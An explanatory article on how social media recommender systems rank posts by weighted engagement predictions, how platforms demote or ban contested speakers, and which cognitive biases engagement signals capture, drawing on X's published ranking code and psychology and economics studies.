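# How recommendation systems exploit cognitive biases, and whether platforms manipulate users by choosing which controversial voices to allow

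## How does a platform decide what, and whom, its users see?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items each user sees. Recommender systems fill the home feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter), choose the next video on YouTube, and suggest films on Netflix and products on Amazon. Social media companies also decide which speakers may hold an account, earn money from it and reach people who do not follow them. Curation is the general term for all the choices that determine what users see, including both the recommender system's selections and the company's decisions about speakers.

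Critics accuse platforms of manipulating users through both parts of curation, ranking and admission. Some argue that ranking systems built to predict people's reactions end up exploiting cognitive biases, which are systematic tendencies in attention, judgement or choice that depart from a stated standard of good reasoning. Others argue that a company can steer opinion by choosing which contested figures stay on its service. A contested figure is a speaker with a following whose presence on a platform is publicly disputed. Both criticisms depend on how ranking and admission work, which is simpler than their reputation suggests.

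### From a pool of posts to an ordered feed

Early social feeds made no predictions and simply showed posts from the accounts a person subscribed to, newest first. As the number of posts grew, people could not keep up. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds, so some rule had to determine which 30% they saw. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2023) explains that most platforms adopted engagement-based ranking, which orders items by the engagement the system predicts from a particular user. Engagement means recorded reactions to an item, such as clicks, replies, shares and watch time. A company may want advertising revenue, loyal users and perhaps a healthier public debate, but those goals don't help it choose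 one post for one person at one moment. Engagement is more practical for that choice because every post shown produces some feedback at once.

A large platform first gathers a pool of candidate posts, because scoring every post for every user would take far too long. On X, a component called Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows, and another called Phoenix searches the rest of the platform for posts that look promising for that user. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog walk-through of the code that X published in August 2026, a typical request gathers a few thousand candidates, scoring narrows these to 50, and 35 appear on the screen. The extra 15 allow for posts that later safety checks remove.

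The system then estimates how likely the user is to like each candidate post, reply to it, share it, watch it through, mute its author, and so on. X's model makes about sixty such estimates per post. The system bases these estimates on how similar users reacted to similar posts. Past behaviour matters far more than age or sex because there is so much of it. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, and skips half the videos, leaves records on more than half a million videos.

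The system then combines the estimates into one number. For a user *u* and a post *p*,

Score(*u*, *p*) = Σ *w*(*r*) × P(*r* | *u*, *p*)

where the sum runs over every kind of reaction *r*, P is the predicted probability that this user will react to this post in that way, and *w* is the weight that the company gives to the reaction. A machine-learned model supplies the probabilities. People at the company choose the weights.

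As an invented example of what the weights can do, suppose a like counts 1, a reply counts 10, and nothing else counts. The model gives post A a 10% chance of a like from a given user and a 1% chance of a reply. It gives post B a 4% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply.

- Post A: (1 × 0.10) + (10 × 0.01) = 0.20
- Post B: (1 × 0.04) + (10 × 0.05) = 0.54

The platform ranks B first, although users like A more than twice as often as B. Nobody at the company has judged either post. Replies count the same toward B's score whether people write them out of anger or to answer a good question.

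The ratio in this example is realistic. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, lists the weights from X's August code as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 4 for a follow, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the post's link to share it elsewhere. A reply therefore has ten times the weight of a like. Replies are rarer than likes, and weights are partly a way to make rare reactions count, so the ratio doesn't mean that X values a reply ten times as highly. If a user has a 2% chance of liking a post and a 0.2% chance of replying (invented figures again), each reaction adds 0.01 to the score.

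Misreadings of this kind spread quickly after the release, mostly about the negative weights. Antipov (2026), in the Russian-language *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists these as −43.2 for pressing "not interested", −31.2 for blocking the author, −58.8 for muting and −234 for reporting the post. Users divided 234 by 0.5, the weight of a like, and claimed that one report cancels 468 likes. X's developers added a correction the next day. The weight is multiplied by the probability that a particular viewer will report the post, which is on average more than a thousand times smaller than the probability of a like. A crowd that opens a post from a group chat link and reports it together should therefore have little effect on its ranking, especially since X counts a negative reaction for ranking only when the viewer saw the post in the home feed.

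X adjusts this sum before setting the final order. Ranking by the sum alone would fill a feed with posts from whichever account the user reacts to most, so X reduces the score of each additional post by the same author, to 62.5% of its original value for the second and 43.75% for the third, with a floor of 25%. It also multiplies the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75. If post B above comes from a stranger, its score falls from 0.54 to 0.405, still well ahead of A. If it is also that stranger's third post in the pool, its score falls to about 0.18, below A's. Other adjustments lift the occasional post by a little-known author to around fifteenth place and spread out similar posts.

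Other platforms use variations of the same scheme. YouTube ranks by expected watch time. It stopped ranking by clicks in 2012, after that approach filled the site with misleading thumbnails. TikTok appears to combine likes, comments and play time. In 2018 Facebook adopted a weighted sum called "meaningful social interactions", which at first gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like. By 2020 it had cut the reshare weight to 1.5. None of these systems predicts individual behavior well. Narayanan reports that people engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok. Ranking is powerful in aggregate, because a small advantage repeated across millions of screens determines which posts a large public sees.

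### What the companies disclose

X is the only major social network to have published parts of its recommendation code, though how much it has disclosed has varied. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, Twitter's 2023 release was the first time a large platform had published its engagement formula. X released a rewritten version in January 2026 but withheld the weights "for security reasons". In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called that code "redacted" and said it gave a pretence of openness while making an audit impossible. The August release addressed much of this complaint by including the working weights, the rules that filter posts for safety, and the code X uses to train and run its ranking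 model.

The published figures change over time. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a running commentary on the releases, a user called Mick found that by early December 2026 the weight of a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight of "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72. He also found a new label for posts that fish for replies. X says that predicted replies no longer count towards the rank of a post with this label, but outsiders cannot confirm that the rule is in effect because one switch is missing from the public code.

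The 2026 code also brought language-model technology into the feed. X describes Phoenix as "a Grok-based transformer model". Grok is the language model made by X's sister company xAI, and a transformer is the type of neural network such models use. The 2023 formula already multiplied predicted probabilities, so Ruggero Lazzaroni, a doctoral researcher at the University of Graz, overstated the change when he told Engadget that the older system had counted likes and shares while the new one predicts them. Engineers used to design many of the signals behind the predictions by hand, but now a network with Grok's architecture derives them from the data, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). Language models also analyze posts. For example, the label for reply-fishing comes from a spam check that runs on Grok.

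Thickstun worries that this shift leaves more of the decision to networks that even X's own engineers cannot readily interpret. Publishing the weights does not solve that problem, because they were always the easy part to read. X supplied synthetic data with its August code, so outsiders can run a small version of the system but cannot check what the deployed one has learned from real users.

Less public information is available about the other companies. Narayanan had to piece together his account from conference papers, sparse official documentation and the internal Facebook files that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked. He says those files contain few documents from after the first half of 2020.

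Even a platform's complete code would not show how much of a speaker's reach comes from ranking, because scores do not translate into audience size at a fixed rate. Users react to what they see, and their reactions feed the next round of predictions, so doubling a post's score may bring much more or much less than double the audience. Researchers therefore measure amplification, the reach that an item or speaker gains from ranking, against a stated baseline. If a politician's post would reach 1,000 people in a chronological feed and reaches 3,000 in the ranked one, the amplification is threefold relative to the chronological feed. A different baseline would give a different figure. A chronological feed is a convenient baseline, but Narayanan warns against treating it as neutral, since it also favours accounts that are already large.

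### From promotion to a ban

A separate set of rules about content and accounts determines whether a post is eligible to be shown, and on what terms. Public debate concentrates on removal, but Gillespie (2022), in *Do Not Recommend?*, lists five other kinds of measure: age limits, regional blocks and temporary holds; labels and warnings; cuts to a creator's income, often with a system of strikes; the platform's own speech, used to answer bad content or model good conduct; and what he calls reduction, which leaves a post up but limits how it circulates. For a controversial figure, the main options can be roughly ordered by severity.

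| Measure | What the platform does |
|---|---|
| Full promotion | Recommends the speaker's posts to people who do not follow the speaker |
| Ineligibility for recommendation | Leaves the posts available to followers and visitors, and stops suggesting them to anyone else |
| Demotion | Ranks the posts lower than their scores would put them, in followers' feeds too |
| Loss of advertising income | Leaves the posts up and stops paying the speaker a share of the revenue |
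| Label | Attaches a fact-check, or a warning that viewers must click through |
| Suspension | Locks the account for a time |
| Permanent ban | Closes the account with no date for return |
| Reinstatement | Reopens a closed account |

This order is approximate. A video-maker who lives on advertising may fear losing income more than a week's suspension, and a platform can impose several measures together, as Twitter did in 2020 when it labelled misleading posts about vaccines and reduced their visibility. The measures at either end of the order are the easiest to notice. Deplatforming, which means removing a speaker's account or refusing the speaker a venue, makes headlines, and so does reversing it. Twitter banned Donald Trump in January 2021 and let him back in November 2022 under its new owner, Elon Musk.

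Platforms can also lower the reach of an item or account without removing it, which is harder to see than removal. This is demotion in the broad sense, and ineligibility for recommendation is a partial form of it. In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would begin to recommend less often videos that came close to breaking its rules or could misinform people in harmful ways, such as those promoting fake cures or a flat earth. The videos stayed on the site, and a channel's subscribers might still see them among their recommendations. By the end of the year, YouTube claimed a 70% average fall in the time Americans spent watching such videos through recommendations from channels they did not subscribe to. Nobody outside the company can easily check the figure, since YouTube decides which videos belong in the category. X's code similarly applies stricter rules to posts from accounts a user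 does not follow, so a post can be shown to its author's followers and hidden from everyone else.

Small demotions can have large effects. Narayanan simulated a post spreading through a network and lowered the chance that each person would notice it. A 10% cut made almost no difference, but a 20% cut reduced the post's reach tenfold because the reshares died out before the post left the author's circle. The exact figures are specific to his toy model, but a sudden drop in reach past some threshold is a general feature of anything that spreads by contagion. A company therefore cannot easily predict how much a mild demotion will reduce a post's reach.

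Users also cannot tell afterwards from a post's reach whether the platform restricted it. Reach varies so much from post to post that a week of low reach is not proof of restriction, and people who suspect a "shadowban" are sometimes wrong. In hidden moderation, a platform limits the spread of content it judges undesirable and does not tell the author. Whether this secrecy is wrong in itself is disputed. In August 2026, X began testing a feature that lets users find out whether it has restricted their posts (Bell, 2026, *X is testing a tool*). The test began with a random group of accounts at least a year old, which can download a summary of the labels applied to them over the past month.

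In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, explained why the company demotes some posts instead of tightening its rules and deleting them. Wherever Facebook draws the line on what is allowed, he wrote, people engage more with content as it approaches that line, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it. A stricter rule would therefore only shift the increased engagement to content near the new line. Gillespie doubts that this is a law of human nature. He also notes that the theory suits Facebook well, because it lets the company act responsibly without accepting responsibility for users' appetite for such content.

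Platform employees, usually in departments called Trust & Safety, write the content rules, revise them often and reserve the right to interpret them. Companies apply these rules to a vast number of posts largely through classifiers, which are programs trained to estimate how likely a post is to be spam, hate speech or misinformation. They also rely on user reports and human reviewers. The teams that build the recommender system are mostly separate from those that moderate content, and outside critics also tend to focus on either recommendation or moderation. Gillespie thinks this division is misleading. The recommender system can use a classifier's estimate that a post is probably hateful as one of its inputs for ranking, in which case ranking and moderation are a single operation.

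### Reaction and considered judgement

Engagement records what people do in the moment, which can differ from their reflective preferences, or what they would choose to see after thinking about it. The two differ when Zuckerberg's users click on what they later say they dislike. Narayanan explains the gap with a distinction that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made famous, between "System 1", which is fast, automatic and emotional, and "System 2", which is slow and deliberate. In Narayanan's example, a TikTok user swipes past a doctor's reminder about flu shots because the doctor does not fit the stereotype of one, then lingers on an angry video and regrets it later. The system logs the split-second swipe as a fact about what the user wants.

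The two systems are useful shorthand but do not accurately describe how the mind is built, and Kahneman himself presented them as convenient fictions. Speed, effort, emotion and lack of awareness do not always occur together, and the speed of a judgment does not by itself show whether it is biased. An experienced nurse can correctly recognise a sick child at a glance, while a partisan can spend an hour carefully constructing reasons for what he already believed. The partisan is showing a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, trust and remember information that fits existing beliefs, which slow thinking does nothing to prevent.

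Engagement signals do not correspond neatly to the two systems either. Pausing over a video requires no decision, writing a reply requires some thought, and copying a link to send to a particular friend may require a good deal. A company could get closer to users' reflective preferences by giving more weight to the more deliberate signals or by asking users what they thought of a post, but it would have less data to work with. YouTube's engineers explained in 2016 that they trained their model on completed views instead of survey answers and thumbs-up votes because they had orders of magnitude more completed views.

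## Which cognitive biases do engagement signals pick up?

A model trained on clicks and completed views learns from whatever made people click and keep watching, and psychologists have studied many of those causes as cognitive biases. It is debatable whether some of the tendencies below are errors in reasoning. Researchers have tested some biases in randomised trials on working websites, and others only in small laboratory studies or by correlation. The findings also depend on which reaction the researchers measured, because people click on some things in private that they would never share with friends.

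### Negative and threatening material

Negativity bias is the tendency to give bad news more attention and weight than equally important good news. The largest test of it outside the laboratory comes from Upworthy, a website that pioneered clickbait. Its editors often proposed 25 headlines for a story, then showed the most promising ones to randomly chosen visitors and counted the clicks. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed 12,448 of these trials, in which about 54,000 headlines drew 2.8 million clicks. All the headlines in a trial led to the same story, so the wording explains the difference in clicks.

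In a headline of average length, about fifteen words, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each extra positive word lowered it by about 1%. The most common negative words were "wrong", "bad" and "awful". These percentages are relative. The average headline drew clicks from 1,390 of every 100,000 people who saw it, so one more negative word would bring in about 32 more. An editor working by instinct might never notice that difference, but a platform can detect it across billions of impressions.

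Negativity bias is usually explained as a response to threat, because overlooking a danger can be fatal, while overlooking good news rarely is. Robertson and colleagues therefore predicted that words of fear, anger and sadness would all attract clicks. Sad words increased clicks, fearful words reduced them, and the result for angry words was inconclusive. In an exploratory analysis of compound emotions, however, outrage and disapproval were associated with higher click rates. The trials therefore support the idea that negative wording in general attracts clicks, but they count against the popular belief that fear does, and the evidence on rage is mixed.

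Upworthy also marketed itself as a source of positive news, so readers who may have come for positive stories still clicked more on negatively worded headlines. That looks like a gap between what readers react to and what they would prefer on reflection. But the archive holds only totals for each headline, and nobody asked readers whether they were glad they had clicked.

Platforms pick up negativity bias through clicks, and probably also through pauses over a post. Sharing also favors negative news, according to *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* contrasts this kind of evidence with findings that positive language is more common than negative language on Twitter. But those findings concern what people write, and people who write positive posts can still stop to read bad news.

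### Prestige, group loyalty and moral outrage

*Social media algorithms exploit how we learn from our peers* (Northwestern University, 2023) summarises a research review by William Brady, a social psychologist at the university, and his colleagues. They propose a broader account of what social media users react to, arguing that people are predisposed to learn from information that is prestigious, in-group, moral or emotional (PRIME). Prestigious information comes from people who seem successful or influential. In-group information comes from or concerns one's own side. Moral information is about right and wrong conduct, and emotional information carries strong feeling.

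Brady thinks these habits once worked well. Copying successful people saves a learner much trial and error. Paying attention to people who break moral norms helps a community sanction them and maintain cooperation, as he writes in Scientific American. Online, the cues behind these habits become unreliable. People can easily fake prestige, and an extreme opinion that keeps appearing with many likes can seem more common than it is, as Brady notes in Kellogg Insight's *Socialized by social media*. Users then judge less accurately whom to imitate and what their own group believes. Platforms record these habits through likes, follows, reposts and replies, and the follower counts they display serve as cues of prestige.

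PRIME is a synthesis of earlier research, and some of its parts have better support than others. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) examined several of these parts together in 2.73 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. They counted the words in each post that expressed emotion, combined emotion with moral judgement, or named one of the two political sides. They then compared these counts with the number of shares, controlling for the account's follower count and for links and pictures.

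| Each additional word of this kind | Difference in shares |
|---|---|
| About the opposing side | +67% |
| Negative emotion | +14% |
| Moral and emotional at once | +10% |
| About one's own side | +5%, which could be chance |
| Positive emotion | −5% |

Each word about the opposing side was associated with 99% more shares for posts by members of Congress and 41% more for posts by news outlets. Such words were also associated with about twice as many "angry" reactions on Facebook. A conservative outlet's tweet about "Joe Biden's latest brain freeze" got more than 15,000 retweets. The pattern is consistent with affective polarisation, the dislike and distrust between supporters of opposing political sides.

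The study cannot show that hostility caused the sharing. One of the most shared posts from a liberal outlet announced that Donald Trump had been impeached, which was major news, so a count of words about opponents picks up some newsworthiness along with the animosity. Shares also depend on how many people saw a post, which the platforms' ranking had already influenced. Rathje and colleagues point out that they could not separate the two.

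The effect of moral language depends on which signal is measured. Posts with moral language were shared more in the Facebook and Twitter data, but moral words reduced clicks in the Upworthy trials. Robertson and colleagues note that reading is private, while sharing is a public act that can show friends which side a person is on. A platform that ranks by reposts and replies may therefore pick up users' taste for moral display, while one that ranks by clicks would miss it even with the same users. *Motivation, Attention, and Visual Platform Design* (2026) cites research finding that moral language grew faster on Twitter and Reddit than in traditional media between 2012 and 2023. This trend is consistent with people learning to write what gets shared, but it could have other causes.

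### Popularity and position

Social proof, also called conformity bias, is the tendency to take other people's choices as a guide to one's own. It can come from the belief that other people know better or from the wish for their approval, which Schedl, Lesota and Masoudian call informational and normative conformity in *The Importance of Cognitive Biases in the Recommendation Ecosystem*. Neither is obviously foolish, but people go wrong when they treat a popular choice as the sum of many independent judgements even though most of those who made it were also following others.

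*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports the classic demonstration, an online experiment called MusicLab. On its website, 14,341 people, most of them from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. Others also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers divided the second group at random among eight separate "worlds", each with its own download counts that started at zero. Every world had the same songs and the same sort of listener, so if quality alone decided success, the same songs should have won in all of them.

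In every world, the hits were further ahead of the rest than among the people who chose independently, and a song's share of the downloads varied a good deal from world to world. The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity among the independent listeners. By that measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The computer scientist Kristina Lerman therefore exaggerates slightly when she writes, in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026), that quality in MusicLab "poorly predicted popularity".

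MusicLab ran in two versions. In the first, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, so only the download counts could influence anyone. In the second, the songs appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, and success became more unequal and less predictable. The second version is closer to a social media feed, where popular items also get better positions. Position bias is the tendency to focus on items because of where they appear in a list, regardless of their merit.

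Hogg and Lerman (2014), in *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, measured the two influences separately. They gave people a list of 100 science stories and asked them to vote for the interesting ones. In their model, the probability that someone votes for story *s* at position *p* is

ρ(*s*, *p*) = *r*(*s*) × *v*(*p*)

where *v* is the probability that the person looks at that position, and *r* is the probability that someone who looks at the story votes for it. By shuffling the list for each new visitor, Hogg and Lerman could estimate both. A story at the top received about five times as much attention as one in the middle. When they displayed earlier votes beside the stories, the vote counts affected a story's popularity about half as much as its position did.

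Engagement data reflects a story's position as well as its appeal. Suppose that 10% of the people who look at story A would vote for it, compared with 40% for story B. Story A is at the top, where every visitor looks at it, and story B is in the middle, where a fifth of visitors do. A then gets votes from 10% of all visitors and B from 8%. A system that counts votes without adjusting for position would rank A above B and keep it at the top, where it would gather still more votes.

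Visible approval can also change people's opinion of something they have already found. In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor randomly altered the ratings of comments on a news site similar to Reddit and watched what later readers did. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. A fake positive rating made the next reader 32% more likely to rate the comment favourably, and it raised the average rating by 25%. Fake negative ratings had no such lasting effect because other readers corrected them. The herding appeared in comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those on economics, IT or general news, and nobody has a good explanation for the difference.

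In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts inverted the popularity chart for a later group of 12,207 listeners, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, although the very best songs eventually recovered.

The effect has limits. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (Epstein, Groh and colleagues, 2021) reproduced the winner-take-all pattern with computer-generated pictures of imaginary animals, but it also discusses a MusicLab-style study that found no social influence. That study used only ten songs, so people could try every one and didn't need to rely on others' choices to decide what to play. Users can't do that on a platform that selects from a few thousand candidate posts per request.

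Like counts, view counts and trending lists show users what is already popular, and the likes that follow become data for the next round of ranking. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) lists position and conformity among the biases that distort recommenders' training data. A user may have liked a post because it was good, because it appeared near the top, or because it already had ten thousand likes.

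### Confirmation bias and earned trust

Confirmation bias, the pull towards information that fits existing beliefs, is easy to confuse with good judgement about sources. In a 1979 experiment, the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 48 students, half of them supporters of the death penalty and half opponents. Each student read about two studies of whether executions deter murder, one with evidence for deterrence and one with evidence against it. The students found the study that agreed with them more convincing, and they reported being surer of their original view afterwards. The studies used different methods, and the experimenters swapped the results between the methods for half the students, so the quality of the methods cannot explain the pattern.

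Lord, Ross and Lepper acknowledged that scrutinizing a surprising result more closely is reasonable in itself. A physicist who reads that a particle has travelled faster than light is right to suspect the equipment first. The students' mistake was to use their opinion to decide which study was better, and then count that study as new support for their opinion.

The same distinction applies to trust in a source. Suppose one newspaper has been right in 90% of its checkable claims and another in 60%, and they now contradict each other on a yes-or-no question about which the reader has no view. If their errors are independent, the odds that the first paper is correct are (0.9 × 0.4) to (0.1 × 0.6), or 6 to 1. A reader who believes the first paper is using higher-order evidence, which is evidence about a source's reliability rather than about the question itself. This isn't biased, provided the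 90% came from checking the paper's claims against what later happened. If the reader had scored the two papers by how often they agreed with him, that would be confirmation bias.

Follows, likes and long reading times look the same whether people favour a source out of bias or because it has earned their trust. Rathje and colleagues cite evidence that people follow and retweet members of their own political side much more than opponents. This shows that the behaviour is common, but not how much of it comes from bias and how much from earned trust. A recommender system that responds to those signals will supply more of the preferred source in either case. How like-minded posts affect people's opinions is a separate question, which calls for experiments that change the feed.

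### Repeated claims

People also tend to believe a statement more if they have seen or heard it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino first reported it in 1977. Three times, two weeks apart, they asked students how sure they were that plausible general-knowledge statements were true. Most statements were new each time, but some were repeated. The students became more confident in the repeated statements, whether true or false.

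Gordon Pennycook, Tyrone Cannon and David Rand ran a version of the test in 2018 using false news headlines laid out as they would appear on Facebook. Seeing a headline once made people rate it as more accurate later, even when it clashed with their politics. Most people still disbelieved most of the false headlines, and repetition did not make absurd claims, such as that the earth is a perfect square, more believable.

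Repetition can be real evidence when it comes from independent sources, such as three witnesses to the same event. Hearing one witness three times adds no evidence, but the claim feels familiar either way. A feed makes the two cases harder to tell apart, because several accounts can repost the same original.

No engagement signal measures this effect directly, because a user can scroll past a claim without reacting and still find it more familiar the next time. The platform repeats claims as a by-product of responding to other signals. Reshares can carry a popular claim into the same feed more than once, and lingering over one post can bring similar ones.

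### Present bias and habit

Present bias is the tendency to give immediate benefits and drawbacks more weight than one did when planning ahead. Economists often model it by multiplying all future benefits and drawbacks by a factor β, which is less than 1. Suppose someone values an extra hour of videos tonight at 5 and the resulting tiredness tomorrow at −8. In the morning, both are in the future, so β reduces them by the same proportion and she plans to go to bed early. At eleven in the evening, the videos are immediate, so β reduces only the tiredness. If β is 0.5, the tiredness now counts as −4, which is less than the videos' 5 in size, so she keeps watching. Her own earlier plan is the standard for judging her choice, so no outside observer has to decide what is good for her.

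Choosing to limit one's own future screen time is a sign of a self-control problem, because someone without one has little reason to restrict her future choices. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports an experiment in which letting people set such limits substantially reduced their use. The experiment also paid some people to reduce their social media use for a while, and their use stayed lower after the payments stopped, which indicates that it is habit-forming. Participants seemed to give little thought to how habits form and to be only partly aware of their self-control problems.

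From these results and a model of habit and temptation, the economists calculated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. The figure is an estimate of how much less people would use the platforms without such problems, so it depends on the model as well as the data. It also implies that most use has other causes. *Digital addiction*, a June 2026 policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, describes the sample as roughly 2,000 American adults. These adults took part in 2020, when the pandemic kept many people at home with their phones.

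Several familiar features make it easy to act on present bias and habit. Autoplay starts the next video unless the viewer intervenes, so continuing to watch takes no decision. Endless scroll removes the bottom of the page, where a reader might otherwise stop. Notifications offer a small immediate reward for coming back. The corresponding engagement signals are watch time, session length and return visits. Allcott and colleagues did not switch these features on and off, however, so their experiment does not show how much of the 31% is due to any of them.

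People can also use a platform against their own wishes without any lapse of self-control. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) tied college students' answers about TikTok and Instagram to real money. Almost all the users were willing to pay for access as things stood, according to a summary from Brookings (2026). Yet *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment with more than 1,000 students, found that users would also pay to have the platforms deactivated across their campus for four weeks. A brief on the working-paper version of the 2025 article gives amounts, which the published version may have revised. Users wanted $59 to leave TikTok while everyone else stayed, but would pay $28 for everyone to leave. For Instagram, the amounts were $47 and $10.

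These answers are consistent. A student who quits alone misses what her friends are talking about, but if everyone quits, there is nothing to miss. If she stays for this reason, she is reasoning correctly in a bad situation, which Bursztyn and colleagues call a product market trap. Her daily visits still count as interest in the engagement data. So a gap between what people use and what they would prefer does not prove a cognitive bias, and critics who cite this study as evidence of exploited psychology have misread it. A sample of college students also cannot represent older users, whose social lives may depend less on either platform.

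### When serving a bias helps

Schedl, Lesota and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Importance of Cognitive Biases in the Recommendation Ecosystem* that some cognitive biases make learning and decisions more efficient, and that recommender systems could use them to users' benefit. One of their examples is the Ikea effect, the tendency to value things more after putting work into them. Of 88 music listeners who made playlists, 48 said they played their own more often than other people's, and 18 said the reverse. Another example is a preference for music from one's own country. Finnish artists made 2.3% of the songs in a large sample of listening data but received 17% of Finnish users' listening.

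Neither finding probably shows a bias. People presumably fill their playlists with songs they like, and Finns may enjoy lyrics in Finnish. Good reasoning doesn't require people to listen to music from each country in proportion to how much it produces. The experiments also showed only that these preferences exist, not whether catering to them makes users better off. But the examples do suggest that a system that tried to correct every regular departure from neutral choice would often give people worse recommendations.

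Hogg and Lerman's experiment offers stronger evidence for Schedl's side. Visible vote counts biased people's judgements and produced herding. Among those who opened a story in full, the share who then voted for it rose from 50% to 66%. But people also opened fewer stories, which saved them effort, and the group still identified the interesting ones about as well as before. Negativity bias can help in a similar way when it leads someone to read a flood warning before the football results.

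Schedl and colleagues use the word "exploitation" for helpful measures too. In the workshop version of their paper, for example, they propose showing recruiters how the wording of a job advertisement changes the pool of applicants. In both versions, they also describe a shop that lists an expensive item first so that the overpriced ones after it look cheap. The two practices depend on predictable human tendencies, but critics of platforms have only the shop's kind of exploitation in mind.

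### Responding to a bias and exploiting it

A platform responds to a bias whenever the bias affects what it shows, and any system that learns from behaviour does this. Exploiting a bias requires two further conditions, because otherwise the accusation would apply equally to a feed people love and one they regret. First, the user must lose something by a standard she would accept on reflection, for instance by believing a falsehood or giving up an evening she had planned to spend otherwise. Second, the company must gain from the error itself, so that it would earn less if she reacted in the way she would endorse.

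The flood warning fails the first condition, since the reader is glad to have seen it. The shop with the expensive item at the top meets both conditions, because the customer overpays and the shop profits only as long as she misjudges the price. Autoplay at eleven at night meets both for a viewer who had decided to stop at ten, if her extra hour earns the company advertising money. The same feature is a convenience for a viewer who had looked forward to a long evening of videos. A feature can therefore exploit one user but not another, and a company that only counts hours watched cannot tell the two viewers apart.

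Neither condition requires intention. A company can profit from an error that none of its staff has identified, particularly when a model has found the pattern in the data. Whether the company knows about the error matters more for blame, and for whether the exploitation amounts to manipulation, a wrongful kind of influence whose definition is also disputed.

One episode at Facebook comes close to meeting both conditions with the company's knowledge. Rathje and colleagues recount a New York Times report on internal research, which found that posts users rated as "bad for the world" received more engagement. Facebook tested a feature that demoted such posts, but decided not to adopt it after engagement fell. The ratings were users' own considered judgements, and the test suggested that acting on them would reduce engagement. The question Facebook asked leaves some doubt, because a person can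 think a post is bad for the world and still, on reflection, want to know that it is circulating.

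## How does an algorithm come to exploit a bias that nobody programmed into it?

A feed can favour bad news even if the engineers who built it know nothing about negativity bias. They train a model to predict reactions, and the model picks up any regularity in human behaviour that improves its predictions, including those that psychologists would call biases. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) argues that the people who use such models often predict one thing while hoping for another. They predict clicks and hope that the clicks reveal preferences.

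Lerman calls the resulting gap functional misalignment, which she defines as a systematic mismatch between an algorithm's skill at predicting observable behaviour and the human goals its predictions should serve. The system works as designed, and nobody needs to have planned the outcome.

### From quick reactions to a feedback loop

Recommendation algorithms learn from data in which quick reactions far outnumber considered judgements. Lerman argues that quick reactions also vary less from person to person, which makes them easier to predict. Most people look twice at a car crash, but whether they think they should have looked depends on their values, their plans and how their day is going. She cites research on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where people relied more on simple cues as the amount of information grew, making their behaviour more predictable. Because training rewards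 any correct prediction, a model can improve most easily by getting better at predicting frequent, regular reactions.

Some engagement is deliberate, though. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had interacted with a post, or avoided doing so, to influence what other people saw. Some users, for example, like posts by authors they believe the platform suppresses. Those likes are still a poor guide to what the users want in their own feeds.

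The system uses its predictions to choose what to show, and users' reactions become its next training data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feed starts with equal amounts of calm and angry posts, and that a user clicks on 5% of the calm ones and 6% of the angry ones. Each week the system sets the mix in proportion to the previous week's clicks on each kind. The ratio of angry to calm posts then grows by a factor of 1.2 every week. Angry posts make up 71% of the feed after five weeks and 86% after ten, even though the user's slight preference for them has not changed.

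Real systems have safeguards that this one lacks, such as X's lower scores for repeated posts by one author. But a small difference in click rates can still grow into a large difference in exposure. The result is hard to reverse because a system that rarely shows calm posts collects little data about them.

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, observed a loop of this kind in a randomised experiment on a large short-video platform. The platform wanted people to get more sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it raised the ranking scores of short videos in which celebrities urged viewers to rest. During the campaign week, late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% among the users assigned to the boost. Their use stayed higher for several weeks after the boost ended.

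Luo and colleagues think the ordinary ranking had shown some users too few celebrity videos to learn how much they liked them. The reminders supplied the missing data, and the system then recommended more material of the same kind. On their reading, the system corrected an error about what people wanted. A less favorable reading is that it discovered something that keeps people up late at night. Usage figures fit both readings because they don't measure whether viewers were glad of the extra videos. In either case, the platform was trying to reduce late-night use, and its recommender system learned from the attempt how to increase it.

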